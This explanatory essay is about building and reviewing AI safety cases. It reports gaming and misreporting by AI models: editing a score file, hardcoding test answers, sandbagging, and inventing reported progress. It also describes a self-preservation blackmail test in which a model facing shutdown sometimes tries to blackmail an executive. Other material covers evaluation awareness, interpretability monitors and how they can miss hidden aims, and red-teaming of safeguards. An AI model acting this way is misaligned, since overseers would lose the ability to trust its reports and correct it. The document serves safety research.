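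- Goal R3, beneath S1: The team has at least the time, money, tools and information that a novice would have. Solution: access and budget records.
- Goal R4, beneath S1: Each member gains more by reporting a flaw than by missing or hiding one. Solutions: contracts with bonuses for success; a check that no member owns shares in the developer.
- Goal R5, beneath S1: The harmful requests in the exercise represent those a novice would make. Solution: expert review.
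- Goal R6, beneath S1: The safeguards in the exercise are no stronger than those in deployment. Solution: a comparison of the two.

The author would draw R1 beside the goal "The red team found no such flaw" and put both beneath the claim that the safeguards hold against novices. The planted flaws in R2 are not in the published sketch, which relies on the contractors' credentials. Credentials are indirect evidence that a team can find flaws, while finding 18 of 20 planted flaws shows it directly, at least for the kinds someone thought to plant.

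R2 compares the team with novices in general, but one unusually talented person could find a flaw and publish it. The 3/*n* rule does apply here if the members are like a random sample of attackers. If 40 such people all fail, up to 7% of similar attackers might still succeed. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues respond by keeping the red team working after release, paying the public to report flaws and letting the team use any method that appears online. The developer also promises to correct dangerous deployments within a month. In their simulation, which uses example values, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable limit after the safeguards fail completely. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow if an attacker could cause the harm in a few days.

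For R3, matching the attackers' resources may not be enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving the red team extra advantages, because a real attacker might put in much more effort. It also recommends separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, so the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. The safety argument could include this separation as another goal.

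R4 needs more than a ban on owning shares. Contractors who receive only a flat wage may get bored and stop looking for new approaches, so the sketch also proposes paying bonuses and removing members who perform much worse than the others. Removing them may make the team less diverse, although the sketch favors a diverse team, since someone with an unusual approach could fail for weeks before finding a flaw that nobody else would. Pay could instead depend partly on documenting new approaches, including unsuccessful ones.

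Red teams usually find a way past the safeguards, so a goal that the safeguards can't be evaded would often be false. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues instead measure how long each red-team member takes to get harmful requests answered, and use these times to estimate how many attackers would give up before causing harm. The goal can then be that evasion takes a novice at least a certain amount of time, and both the team's successes and its failures can be evidence for it. Converting time into risk is much less certain, and they describe their calculation as a "toy model" with highly uncertain values.

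They also claim that the model behaves in the exercise as it would in deployment. They base this partly on the observation that models did not seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to get through safety testing, which is less reassuring after the 2026 results on evaluation awareness. But they also argue that a model with bad aims of its own would be unlikely to want to help a novice cause large-scale harm. This reason doesn't depend on whether the model can recognize a test, so evaluation awareness weakens their argument about misuse less than it would weaken a claim that the model itself won't scheme.

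## What can interpretability results support?

Interpretability can appear in a GSN argument as a goal or as a solution. A hospital might need to show that "Doctors can understand why the system recommended this referral," which requires an explanation that suits its doctors. The developer of a frontier model might use measurements of the model's internal activity as a solution, citing them as evidence for another goal, such as "The model has no hidden aim." The developer then needs a method that would have found a hidden aim if there were one, even if nobody fully understands the model.

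### Understanding as the goal

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a GSN pattern for goals like the hospital's. Its top goal is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. Three goals support it:

- **Right method.** The method gives the type of explanation that the top goal calls for, and is faithful enough to how the model works.
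- **Right context.** The explanation reaches the right people at the right time, in a setting where they can use it.
- **Right format.** Those people can understand it.

Whoever writes the safety argument has to specify what "interpretable" means. It may mean that people can follow how the model works, or only that a later analysis can show which inputs affected a decision.

Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One neural network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians work in similar steps, so they can follow the system's logic. Ward and Habli say the map is a faithful explanation by definition, because the second network works from it.

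They are right about the map, because a clinician who sees a mistake in it knows that the diagnosis started from bad information. But nobody has interpreted either network, and the second could base its diagnosis on a detail of the map that a clinician would ignore. The example therefore gives stronger support to the goal that clinicians can check an intermediate step than to the goal that they can understand the decision.

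Explanations produced by later analysis are harder to trust. Ward and Habli cite research showing that even explanations that fit a model closely can mislead people. The explanations may not capture causes, very different ones may fit equally well, and a small change in the input can change an explanation a lot. A survey finding that doctors are satisfied with the explanations would therefore be evidence for the format goal but not for faithfulness.

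Barrett and colleagues apply a similar idea to the people who approve an AI system. Their "Personal Understanding Statement" is a small assurance case that a decision-maker understands enough to make a particular decision. The evidence comes from testing whether they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the relevant material. The statement also records what the person doesn't understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have designed these tests but haven't yet tried them on decision-makers. An executive could presumably pass without knowing how the model works inside, which is acceptable if the safety argument doesn't depend on that.

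### An argument from internal features

Anthropic's 2024 sketch is about a model that may be capable of sabotaging its developer's work, a level of capability the company calls ASL-4 but had not yet fully defined. The hypothetical developer trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's internal activity from a few patterns at a time. Many of these patterns, called features, seem to match recognizable concepts. The developer looks for features related to sabotage, such as deception or the intent to carry out a harmful plan. If one of the most worrying features activates during use, the system ends the session. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model.

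| Claim | Evidence the developer would need | Gap that Anthropic acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't sabotage work or oversight without setting off the monitoring | In three deliberately misaligned models, the features activate in every act of sabotage but not in benign situations, and switching them off stops the sabotage | The features may also activate in harmless situations, such as writing about a fictional villain |
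| The developer has found the features that matter | Experiments on how many training examples it takes to plant a hidden behavior, and how many to learn a feature | Ruling out missing features may take an impractical amount of data |
| The model behaves the same in tests and in deployment | The model still behaves well when researchers alter its internal activity so that it treats a test as real | The alteration may produce unusual activity that changes the model's behavior |
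| The whole procedure catches misaligned models | A red team builds misaligned models and none escapes detection | It is unclear what counts as success if one escapes and the developer then improves the procedure |

Anthropic claims only that monitoring the features works, not that they correctly describe how the model computes. Researchers can test this claim by counting what the monitoring catches. The argument then depends heavily on the deliberately misaligned models, and there are only three. The developer chooses models that it considers representative, so they aren't a random sample. Even if they were, catching all three would show with 95% confidence only that the method misses fewer than 63% of misaligned models, since (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05.

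The experiments are also imaginary, and the sketch assumes they turn out well. Anthropic says that none of its three sketches fully deals with the risk of sabotage.

### Detecting misalignment or removing it

AISI illustrates three ways to use interpretability in a safety case:

- **Detection, checked by a red team.** The team tries to get a misaligned model past the detector.
- **Detection, backed by other evidence.** AISI doesn't specify the evidence, but it could include experiments showing that the internal patterns affect what the model does.
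- **Mitigation.** The developer uses interpretability to remove the misalignment. The argument then needs a goal that the removal worked.

It is hard to use one detector both to detect misalignment and to mitigate it. If a developer trains a model until the warning features stop activating, the misalignment may be gone, or the model may now represent it in a way that the detector misses. Anthropic's hypothetical developer avoids this problem by never training the model on the features. Another developer could use one detector in training and keep a second for testing, but would have to argue that the two don't miss the same kinds of misalignment.

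### Games with planted behaviors

In an auditing game, one team plants something in a model and another team tries to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by AISI researchers, describes a game in which a red team trained five models, two of which sandbagged. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes, and classified one of the five correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

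A linear probe is a simple formula that separates two kinds of internal activity, here those during honest and dishonest statements. The probes gave high readings for one of the sandbagging models across many tests. But the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, and recommended deploying only that model.

The team had some reason for its distrust, because the probes also reacted to harmless habits that the red team had trained into some models, and a poor choice of baseline made another harmless model look suspicious. On the second sandbagging model, one probe didn't work at all, though the team's own checks revealed this. In GSN terms, the team had a correct measurement but too little support for the goal "A high reading means that the model is sandbagging."

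Training a model on a single correct answer was more useful. It restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, although the blue team ran out of time during the game to try it on the second. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues note that detection rates can't be estimated from only one blue team and ten models, five of which came from a practice game.

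In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

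| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many automatically written texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that alters internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools were external, meaning they didn't look inside the model. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by more than three percentage points on models with stronger training against confessing. Sparse autoencoders helped with one model that was skeptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this skepticism in one of 16 runs without them and in eight with them, but two of the external tools led to success in 15.

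Some of the failures came from how the agent used the tools. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The autoencoder found features related to those problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A safety argument that cites an interpretability tool therefore needs a goal about how investigators use it.

Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would accuse a model that has none. This matters because three of the blue team's four mistakes in the first phase of the sandbagging game were false accusations.

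### Reading words that the model doesn't write

In July 2026, Anthropic published a new method for reading a model's internal activity in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, finds words that the activity makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later. For each layer of the network, the researchers calculate

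J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity in layer ℓ at position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The derivative describes how a small change in the first would affect the second, and E is an average over positions in 1,000 texts. The researchers multiply the model's current activity by J_ℓ, then apply the step that normally turns final activity into words. This gives a score for every word in the vocabulary, and they read the words with the highest scores.

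Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) shows experimentally that these patterns affect the model's answers. When researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the readings, and Claude answered "8". When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

The researchers also used the lens on a blackmail test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair, then learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. In 180 runs, it never attempted blackmail. But the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", so the researchers removed the patterns for these and related words and ran the test again. The model then wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

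This is evidence against G5, the goal in the safety argument that the coding agent behaves in deployment as it does in comparable tests. By the 3/*n* rule, the original 180 runs would have supported a blackmail rate below 1.7%, but only if repeated runs of six prompts were treated as independent. The experiment resembles the one in Anthropic's 2024 sketch, where the hypothetical model never misbehaved after researchers made it treat a test as real. The experiment doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail people in 7% of similar real situations, because removing the patterns may have changed more than the model's awareness of the test. The model also still refused in most runs, citing ethical reasons.

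Anthropic has also applied the lens to cases from its pre-release model audits. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the readings as the model wrote the false values. The edit already showed that the model had cheated, and the reading suggests that the edit was more than an innocent mistake.

An earlier case appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the testing report that Anthropic published with the model. The model received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. It ignored them and reported invented progress in interpretability. The readings included "fake" and "injection", which suggests that the model had recognized the results as an attempt to manipulate it and was not simply covering up bad news about Anthropic. This helps explain why it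 left out the results, but it still invented the progress it reported.

In both cases, the internal evidence helped explain suspicious behavior that was already visible. A developer who wants to rule out a hidden aim must instead interpret the absence of warning signs, often in a model that has done nothing suspicious.

### From a known aim to an unknown one

The same paper tests the lens on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then become misaligned more broadly. The researchers gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and took readings at the start of its responses. Words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared often in these readings, but almost never in those from a normal version of the model.

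Suppose a developer repeats this test on a new model and finds no such words. An argument from that result might look like this:

- Goal H1: The new model has no hidden aim of deceiving its users when it writes code.
  - Context C1: the model version, the list of warning words and the settings of the lens.
- Strategy S1, beneath H1: argue from the absence of warning words.
- Goal H2, beneath S1: Warning words almost never appear in the new model's readings on the 40 requests. Solution: the readings.
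- Goal H3, beneath S1: The lens reads patterns that affect what models do. Solution: the replacement experiments.
- Goal H4, beneath S1: Warning words appear in models that researchers know to have such an aim. Solution: the readings from the misaligned model.
- Goal H5, beneath S1: Warning words would also appear in the new model if it had such an aim. Undeveloped. **This is the weakest step.**
- Goal H6, beneath S1: The 40 requests include situations in which the aim would be active. Undeveloped.

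H4 is about a model with misalignment that researchers had produced and studied, while H5 is about a model whose aims nobody knows. Testing more planted aims would strengthen H4, but would help with H5 only if aims that arise by themselves leave similar traces. AuditBench gives reason to doubt this, because results often failed to carry over even between ways of planting a behavior. Models that learned a behavior from documents describing it were the easiest to audit, and the coding model's training also began with such documents. Sheshadri and colleagues add that this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than a behavior that emerges more gradually.

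Another doubt is that the warning words in the coding model's readings may partly reflect documents about cheating that it had trained on. The words already appeared after that training, before the reinforcement learning in which the model learned to cheat. A model that developed the same aim without such documents might produce fewer warning words. But later safety training reduced both the warning words and the misbehavior, so the lens probably measures something relevant.

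The lens could also miss an aim because its patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's activity, and the basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, a word or piece of a word. The paper doesn't claim that all misaligned reasoning uses these patterns, and it suggests that a well-practiced misbehavior might not. The choice of requests matters for H6, since even the misaligned coding model showed no warning signal on requests unrelated to coding.

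Researchers could support H5 better by using the lens to predict misbehavior in models where nobody planted it, then checking the predictions by other means. If the predictions were often correct, that would show that the method can find aims nobody planted. But researchers still couldn't reliably count the aims it missed, because the other checks might miss some of them too.

No published safety case for a real frontier model appears to rest a main claim on evidence from the model's internals. Anthropic's 2024 sketch of a safety case does rest a main claim on such evidence, but the results it uses are imaginary. That year, Balesni and colleagues wrote that there was no scientific consensus on what evidence would validate the assumptions behind arguments about scheming. H5 is one such assumption, and the games and experiments since then have not established it.

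## Does searching for defeaters work better than dividing claims from the top?

H5 was the goal that warning words would also appear in a new model if it had a hidden aim. An author could write it as a doubt instead: "Unless the new model has such an aim and the lens doesn't reveal it." This is a defeater, a reason why a claim might be false or unsupported. Some safety engineers build whole arguments by listing defeaters and trying to remove them one at a time.

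### Confidence as the removal of doubt

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* borrows the philosopher Francis Bacon's idea that a claim is justified only to the extent that someone has eliminated the reasons for doubting it. On this view, a successful test supports a claim only once whoever makes the argument explains which doubt the test removes.

They use the argument "Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird" to distinguish three kinds of defeater. The last column applies the same distinction to the case of the developer whose model failed fifty hacking tasks.

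| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | The hacking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | Someone has already used the model for a serious attack |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is a bat | The test report is about an older model |
| Undercutting | The inference | Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is too young to fly | The tasks require different skills from a real attack |

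The undercutting defeater in the last column attacks the warrant W1, which was missing from the GSN version of that argument. Goodenough and colleagues' method makes such an omission less likely, because the author has to write down the rule behind each inference and ask when that rule would fail.

Their worked example comes from the infusion pump. It concerns the claim that the markings on the keypad are unambiguous:

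- Unless experts can find ambiguities in the design. Evidence: a design review found none.
  - But the experts may have reviewed an old design. Eliminated.
  - Unless the review process was poor. Eliminated, because it followed accepted practice.
- Unless users have made errors because of the markings. Evidence: the logs show no user errors.
  - But the logs may be inaccurate. Eliminated.
  - Unless there were too few trials to expose every ambiguity. Eliminated.
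  - Unless the users were atypical. Open.
  - Unless the conditions of use were atypical. Open.

Goodenough and colleagues count only the six most specific doubts and write their confidence in the claim as 4|6, or "four out of six". This means that two known reasons for doubt remain, not that there is a 67% chance that the markings are clear.

An author who thought of only the four eliminated doubts could write 4|4 for the same keypad and the same evidence, and the case would look stronger. Goodenough and colleagues reply that the total matters less than the doubts that remain, but this author would list no remaining doubts. The count also gives every doubt the same weight. It helps track the remaining work, but it can't show which of two safety cases deserves more confidence.

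Searching for defeaters still involves decomposition. One doubt about the keypad is that a user might press two keys at once, and eliminating it requires the same evidence as goal G2.1 in the pump argument. A list of rebutting defeaters, much like a hazard list, can be incomplete. Goodenough and colleagues include this possibility in their diagram as a separate defeater, that the designers may not have identified every relevant design error. They acknowledge that people can always think of further doubts, which most newcomers find disturbing. In practice, an author stops when no further doubt seems credible.

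Asking for doubts may still change how an engineer thinks. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes adding eliminative argumentation to GSN. The company asks the engineer writing the safety case to argue that the system is unsafe, so that the usual tendency to look for confirming evidence helps expose faults. This is plausible, but a company's account of its own practice is weak evidence that the method finds more faults than an ordinary review would.

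### Drawing a challenge in GSN

Since 2021, GSN authors have had a standard way to draw defeaters. In Version 3, a dashed arrow runs from a goal or solution to whatever it challenges, which can be any element or arrow in the diagram. A cross marks anything that a challenge has defeated. A reviewer could challenge the hacking argument like this:

- Goal G1: The model could not carry out a serious cyberattack, even if its user tried to make it do so.
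- Strategy S1, beneath G1: argue from the model's failure on easier hacking tasks. **Defeated.**
  - Challenge CG1, to S1: The tasks don't test whether the model can trick an employee into revealing a password. Solution: the list of tasks.
- Goal G2, beneath S1: The model completed none of the fifty tasks. Solution: the test report.

The reviewer accepts the test report, so the cross goes on S1, not G2. SCSC warns that reviewers often challenge valid evidence when they should challenge the inference from it. G1 may still be true, but it no longer has any support. If the developer added a test of trickery and the model failed that too, the developer could challenge CG1, and the cross would move from S1 to CG1.

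No rule determines how far a defeat spreads up the diagram, so SCSC leaves this to expert judgment. In one of its examples, a goal has separate support from the product, the process and records of use. If the records prove worthless, the goal has less support but may still hold.

SCSC also uses the terms differently from Goodenough and colleagues. In its guidance, a challenge "rebuts" if it has its own supporting argument and "undercuts" if it consists of new facts. SCSC admits in the standard that it uses these words inconsistently and promises to fix this in the next version. Until then, a reviewer should state whether a challenge targets the claim, the evidence or the inference.

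### Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 combines a search for defeaters with an argument that starts from a top claim. The writer builds a positive argument in CAE, then looks for doubts about each part and adds smaller arguments that confirm or refute them. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) recommends keeping these smaller arguments on record, so that later assessors can see the doubts already considered. It describes purely eliminative argumentation as a "contrary approach", although the same tools support it.

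Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) judge confidence in a case from four perspectives: whether the logic is sound, how probable the claims are, how well the argument survives challenges, and what risks remain. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Aircraft engineers can consult accident records to decide whether a doubt is credible, but when a claim is about scheming, the developer and the reviewer may disagree about which doubts are credible.

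### DeepMind's argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published the scheming inability case that RobotCorp's team later tried to reuse. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed it from outside the company using Assurance 2.0, and described the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end.

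In outline, DeepMind's argument runs as follows:

- Claim C1: The model, in its deployment, could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.
  - Claim C1.1: To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need **both** of these abilities:
    - stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, because ordinary oversight stops employees who lack it;
    - basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of itself and its deployment that it can use. Evidence: expert consensus.
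  - Claim C1.2: The model lacks **at least one** of them.
    - It lacks such stealth. Evidence: five tests.
    - It lacks sufficient situational awareness. Evidence: eleven tests.

The argument is logically valid, and its conclusion appears to hold even if DeepMind is wrong about one of the two abilities. If a reader sees a 20% chance that DeepMind is wrong about each ability, and the errors are independent, the chance that the model has both is only 4%.

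### Doubts about the claims

Two of the reviewers went through every element of the argument, each taking one branch and then criticizing the other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted ten of them. Five of the 20 show the range:

| What DeepMind claims | Doubt | Noted by DeepMind? | Reviewers' suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could not cause severe harm | The argument covers only harm through scheming, in one internal deployment | No | Narrow the claim, or argue about other routes to harm |
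| Severe harm requires both abilities | Either ability might be enough | No | Show that the model lacks both |
| Oversight of the model is at least as strong as oversight of employees | Cost pressure may weaken it | Yes | Limit the claim to a setting with specified oversight |
| The stealth tests reflect real scheming | The results may not carry over to sabotage of code or research | Yes | Add tests, or argue that the results do carry over |
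| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Few people took the tests, and their results were noisy | Yes | None |

The scope problem starts with the wording of C1. DeepMind's abstract describes the model as "almost certainly incapable" of this kind of harm, while C1 says it "could not" cause severe harm and doesn't mention scheming. The safety case doesn't define "severe harm", or say whether "internal deployment" covers only DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers understood that the broad wording was intentional, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. If so, C1 depends on evidence about oversight, and the case provides little of it.

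The doubts about C1.1 weaken the logic most. The reviewers argue that a model with no situational awareness could still cause harm if people supplied the information it needed, and that a model without stealth could do so if people supported what it was doing. If either ability is enough by itself, the developer has to show that the model lacks both, so the step that looked like a backup is a second way for the argument to fail. With the same 20% doubt about each, the chance that the model has at least one ability is 1 − 0.8² = 36%.

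The reviewers also looked for counter-examples to DeepMind's premise that humans "subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." They give two main ones:

- In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses in the UK alone of $2 billion or more.
- In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million.

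CrowdStrike is a good counter-example to the premise as DeepMind words it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss is less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers count as severe. Both incidents were accidents, while DeepMind's supporting text is about employees who try to sabotage a company. DeepMind could avoid both counter-examples by limiting the premise to sabotage, but it would then have to explain why oversight that missed an accident would catch sabotage.

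The "expert consensus" on situational awareness also had weak support. DeepMind cites two works for it. Cotra's supports the claim that deliberate scheming needs some situational awareness, but doesn't establish how much. The work by Ngo and colleagues also discusses alignment failures that need none. A reviewer who checked only that each claim had a citation would have missed these problems.

### Doubts about the evidence

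Assurance 2.0 assesses evidence by whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The reviewers used this method to rate DeepMind's test results, and gave their ratings in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on those tasks | Moderate |
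| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

An example shows why the broader claims get less support. Suppose a model without situational awareness would fail a task 96% of the time, and a model with it might still fail 80% of the time, perhaps because it uses the tools badly. A failure is then only 0.96 ÷ 0.80 = 1.2 times as likely if the model lacks awareness. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that the model lacks awareness should raise that to about 55% after a failure.

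Several tests add up to stronger evidence only if they are independent. Eleven independent failures of this kind would multiply the odds by 1.2¹¹, or about 7.4, and raise the reader's confidence to 88%. But nine of DeepMind's eleven tasks all test whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish its work, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Three failures multiply the odds by about 1.7 and raise the reader's confidence to only 63%.

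The five stealth tests have a similar problem. The reviewers judged that two meaningfully support DeepMind's claim, two are weak evidence against it, and one adds little because a model could also fail it through poor planning.

The two reviewers said that examining the evidence from different angles was valuable but that the ratings themselves were "not directly useful". Distinguishing a narrow claim from a broad one seems more useful than the labels "moderate" and "weak". DeepMind could truthfully report that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular tasks, but establishing C1 would take much more than that.

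### Three counter-cases

A list of 20 doubts doesn't show which matter most or how they fit together, so the reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. In these, they argued that DeepMind had not justified its claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm, without trying to prove that it would.

The counter-case that DeepMind relies too much on its tests has six parts, any of which would be enough if it were strong. Two are the narrow range of situational awareness tests and the lack of any check for sandbagging. A more general one is that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which no known method can establish through testing alone. By the 3/*n* rule, that would take three billion trials without a failure. This objection would defeat any inability argument that relied only on behavioral tests, so it doesn't show a particular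 fault in DeepMind's. The target is also far stricter than the 0.1% risk of catastrophe that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example. The objections about narrow tests and sandbagging are more useful because DeepMind could act on them.

**DeepMind relies too much on human oversight in its safety case.** It doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, who can stop it or how quickly. It also assumes that oversight designed for employees would work as well on a system that acts faster and produces more than people can check. Review may weaken as staff come to trust the model. In one DeepMind test, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

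DeepMind's safety case covers the model's test results but not the organization that produces and relies on them. The reviewers ask what would ensure that results for one version still apply after an update, that the test software works correctly, that commercial pressure doesn't override safety concerns, and that the people involved are competent. With a stronger internal process, someone might have questioned one of the thresholds, which DeepMind itself describes as "somewhat arbitrary".

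The last counter-case is a reason to take process evidence more seriously. Without it, evidence about the model may soon be out of date, though process evidence can't show that a model is safe. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors within four months, but set no measurable condition for when it would stop holding. The case depends on the model lacking planning and situational awareness, but DeepMind had commercial reasons to improve both because they make a model more useful.

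The reviewers drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left them out of the paper to save space. Readers therefore can't check whether the diagrams meet the standards the reviewers applied to DeepMind, such as including a side-claim for every step.

### How much confidence is left?

The reviewers did not estimate how likely C1 is to be true. In Assurance 2.0, assessors normally do this after the author has dealt with the defeaters, and DeepMind had not done so. It called its own defeaters important but still expected the case to hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk from each defeater or explain why that risk was acceptable.

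The review would give a decision-maker good reasons to delay or ask for more evidence, but no new estimate of the danger. This is reasonable, since an estimate based on an argument with unresolved gaps could be misleading. The review would be less helpful if the decision-maker had to choose between two imperfect models.

Counting defeaters can't replace an estimate. The list of 20 includes the same doubt, about sandbagging and similar problems, twice, once for each set of tests. That doubt could make both sets misleading at once, so it matters much more than the doubt about noisy human results, even though each entry counts as one defeater.

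The review may also be too harsh if DeepMind published the safety case only as research. The reviewers couldn't tell whether it had done that or had used the case to decide on deployment, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision. They also praised the case for being unusually explicit about its structure and weaknesses, and many of their doubts would have been harder to raise about a vaguer document.

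### Did the structure find the doubts?

Dividing the claims from the top probably helped reveal the doubts about "both" and "at least one". If DeepMind had written only that the model "lacks the stealth and awareness needed for severe harm", a reader might never have asked whether one ability was enough. Each defeater in the published list carries the number of the claim it challenges, but the numbering doesn't show that the decomposition led to all of them.

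But the reviewers report that they had already raised many of the doubts before the structured analysis, when each of them simply read the paper and wrote down concerns. More experienced reviewers found more doubts. The team then used the structured analysis to make many of these doubts more specific and connect them to evidence. The initial reading was not a pure test of unstructured review, since the team had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before and DeepMind's argument was already divided into claims.

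The first reading also produced some important points that the structured review never fully developed. One was that DeepMind's inability argument depended on human oversight, as a control argument would. Barrett and colleagues later ran into this problem when they tried to reuse the argument for RobotCorp. Reviewers who go through a case one claim at a time can easily lose sight of a doubt about what kind of argument the whole case makes.

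The evidence so far favors using defeaters to check a decomposed argument, but it doesn't show that they can replace decomposition. It comes from a single review with no comparison group, and Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote it, helped develop Assurance 2.0. Researchers could adapt the planted-mistake test for comparing notations by having some teams search for defeaters and others do an ordinary review.

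### Estimating the doubts that nobody found

No search can prove that its list of defeaters is complete, but two independent searches can give some idea of what is missing. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from how many marked fish they catch a second time. Suppose one team finds 12 defeaters, another finds 15, and nine appear on both lists. The estimated total is

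12 × 15 ÷ 9 = 20.

Together, the teams have found 18, so about two are missing. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every defeater is equally easy to find, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Both teams will tend to find the obvious defeaters and miss the obscure ones, so the real number missing is probably higher. The method is still useful as a warning, because two lists with little in common would suggest that many defeaters are still missing. The DeepMind review can't provide such an estimate, because the two people who looked for logical defeaters started with different branches.

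A language model could serve as an extra reviewer and suggest hundreds of defeaters in a few minutes. This might help with obscure doubts, especially if its training data covered accidents in industries where the human reviewers had never worked. But someone would still have to judge which suggestions were credible, and a long list could make the few that mattered hard to find. A test with planted mistakes could measure how useful the suggestions are, as long as it also counted false alarms. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated safety documents can look coherent without supporting real human understanding, and a long list of defeaters with a neat answer to each could easily have this problem. Like an AI monitor, the reviewing model might also share faults with the model under review, and if they are the same model, it might have a reason to leave some doubts out.

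## Should the argument start from the evidence instead of a safety claim?

Reviewers who look for defeaters still need somebody's safety claim to attack. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, would have developers publish their evidence whether or not they can defend such a claim. In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he proposes that companies publish risk reports. A risk report is a developer's account of the evidence for and against danger from its model, usually ending in a risk estimate. Greenblatt's version covers the whole company, and he thinks it could do without the estimate. It would include:

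- whether the company kept its safety commitments, and how much good this did;
- incidents, such as misbehavior by a model, a security breach, or a mistake that would increase future risk if nobody corrected it;
- interviews with employees about present and future risks;
- risks that the company has too little evidence to rule out.

A risk report should include everything significant that would help an outsider estimate the risk. In GSN, by contrast, a test result or document appears in the diagram because it supports or challenges something already there. A security breach in another project might have no place under the goal "The model could not carry out a serious cyberattack", but it would belong in a risk report.

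Ideally, Greenblatt would have outsiders write the report inside the company, with the same access as employees but no role in management. Other independent reviewers would check what the company removed before publication and say publicly whether the missing passages contained key evidence of risk. He isn't sure that outsiders would judge the evidence better than a good internal safety team. But the public can more easily criticize a company for turning away a named group than for changing who works on an internal team.

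### The effect on the people who write it

Greenblatt's main objection to safety cases is that he thinks writing them would make researchers worse at judging risk, because their job would be to argue that the model is safe. He expects the effect to be stronger because the company very likely wouldn't stop if the argument failed, so the document would serve little purpose except to make the company look good. People writing a risk report are at least asked to give the strongest arguments on both sides.

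A commenter on the Redwood Research post doubted that the name would matter much, because researchers who would leave extreme dangers out of a safety case would also leave them out of a risk report. Greenblatt partly agrees, since a company could press its staff to play down risks in either document. But the two differ in more than name, because a safety case can legitimately leave out a serious incident that doesn't affect any claim in its argument, whereas leaving it out of a risk report would defeat the report's purpose. Neither Greenblatt nor the commenter cites an experiment, so both are guessing at the size of the effect.

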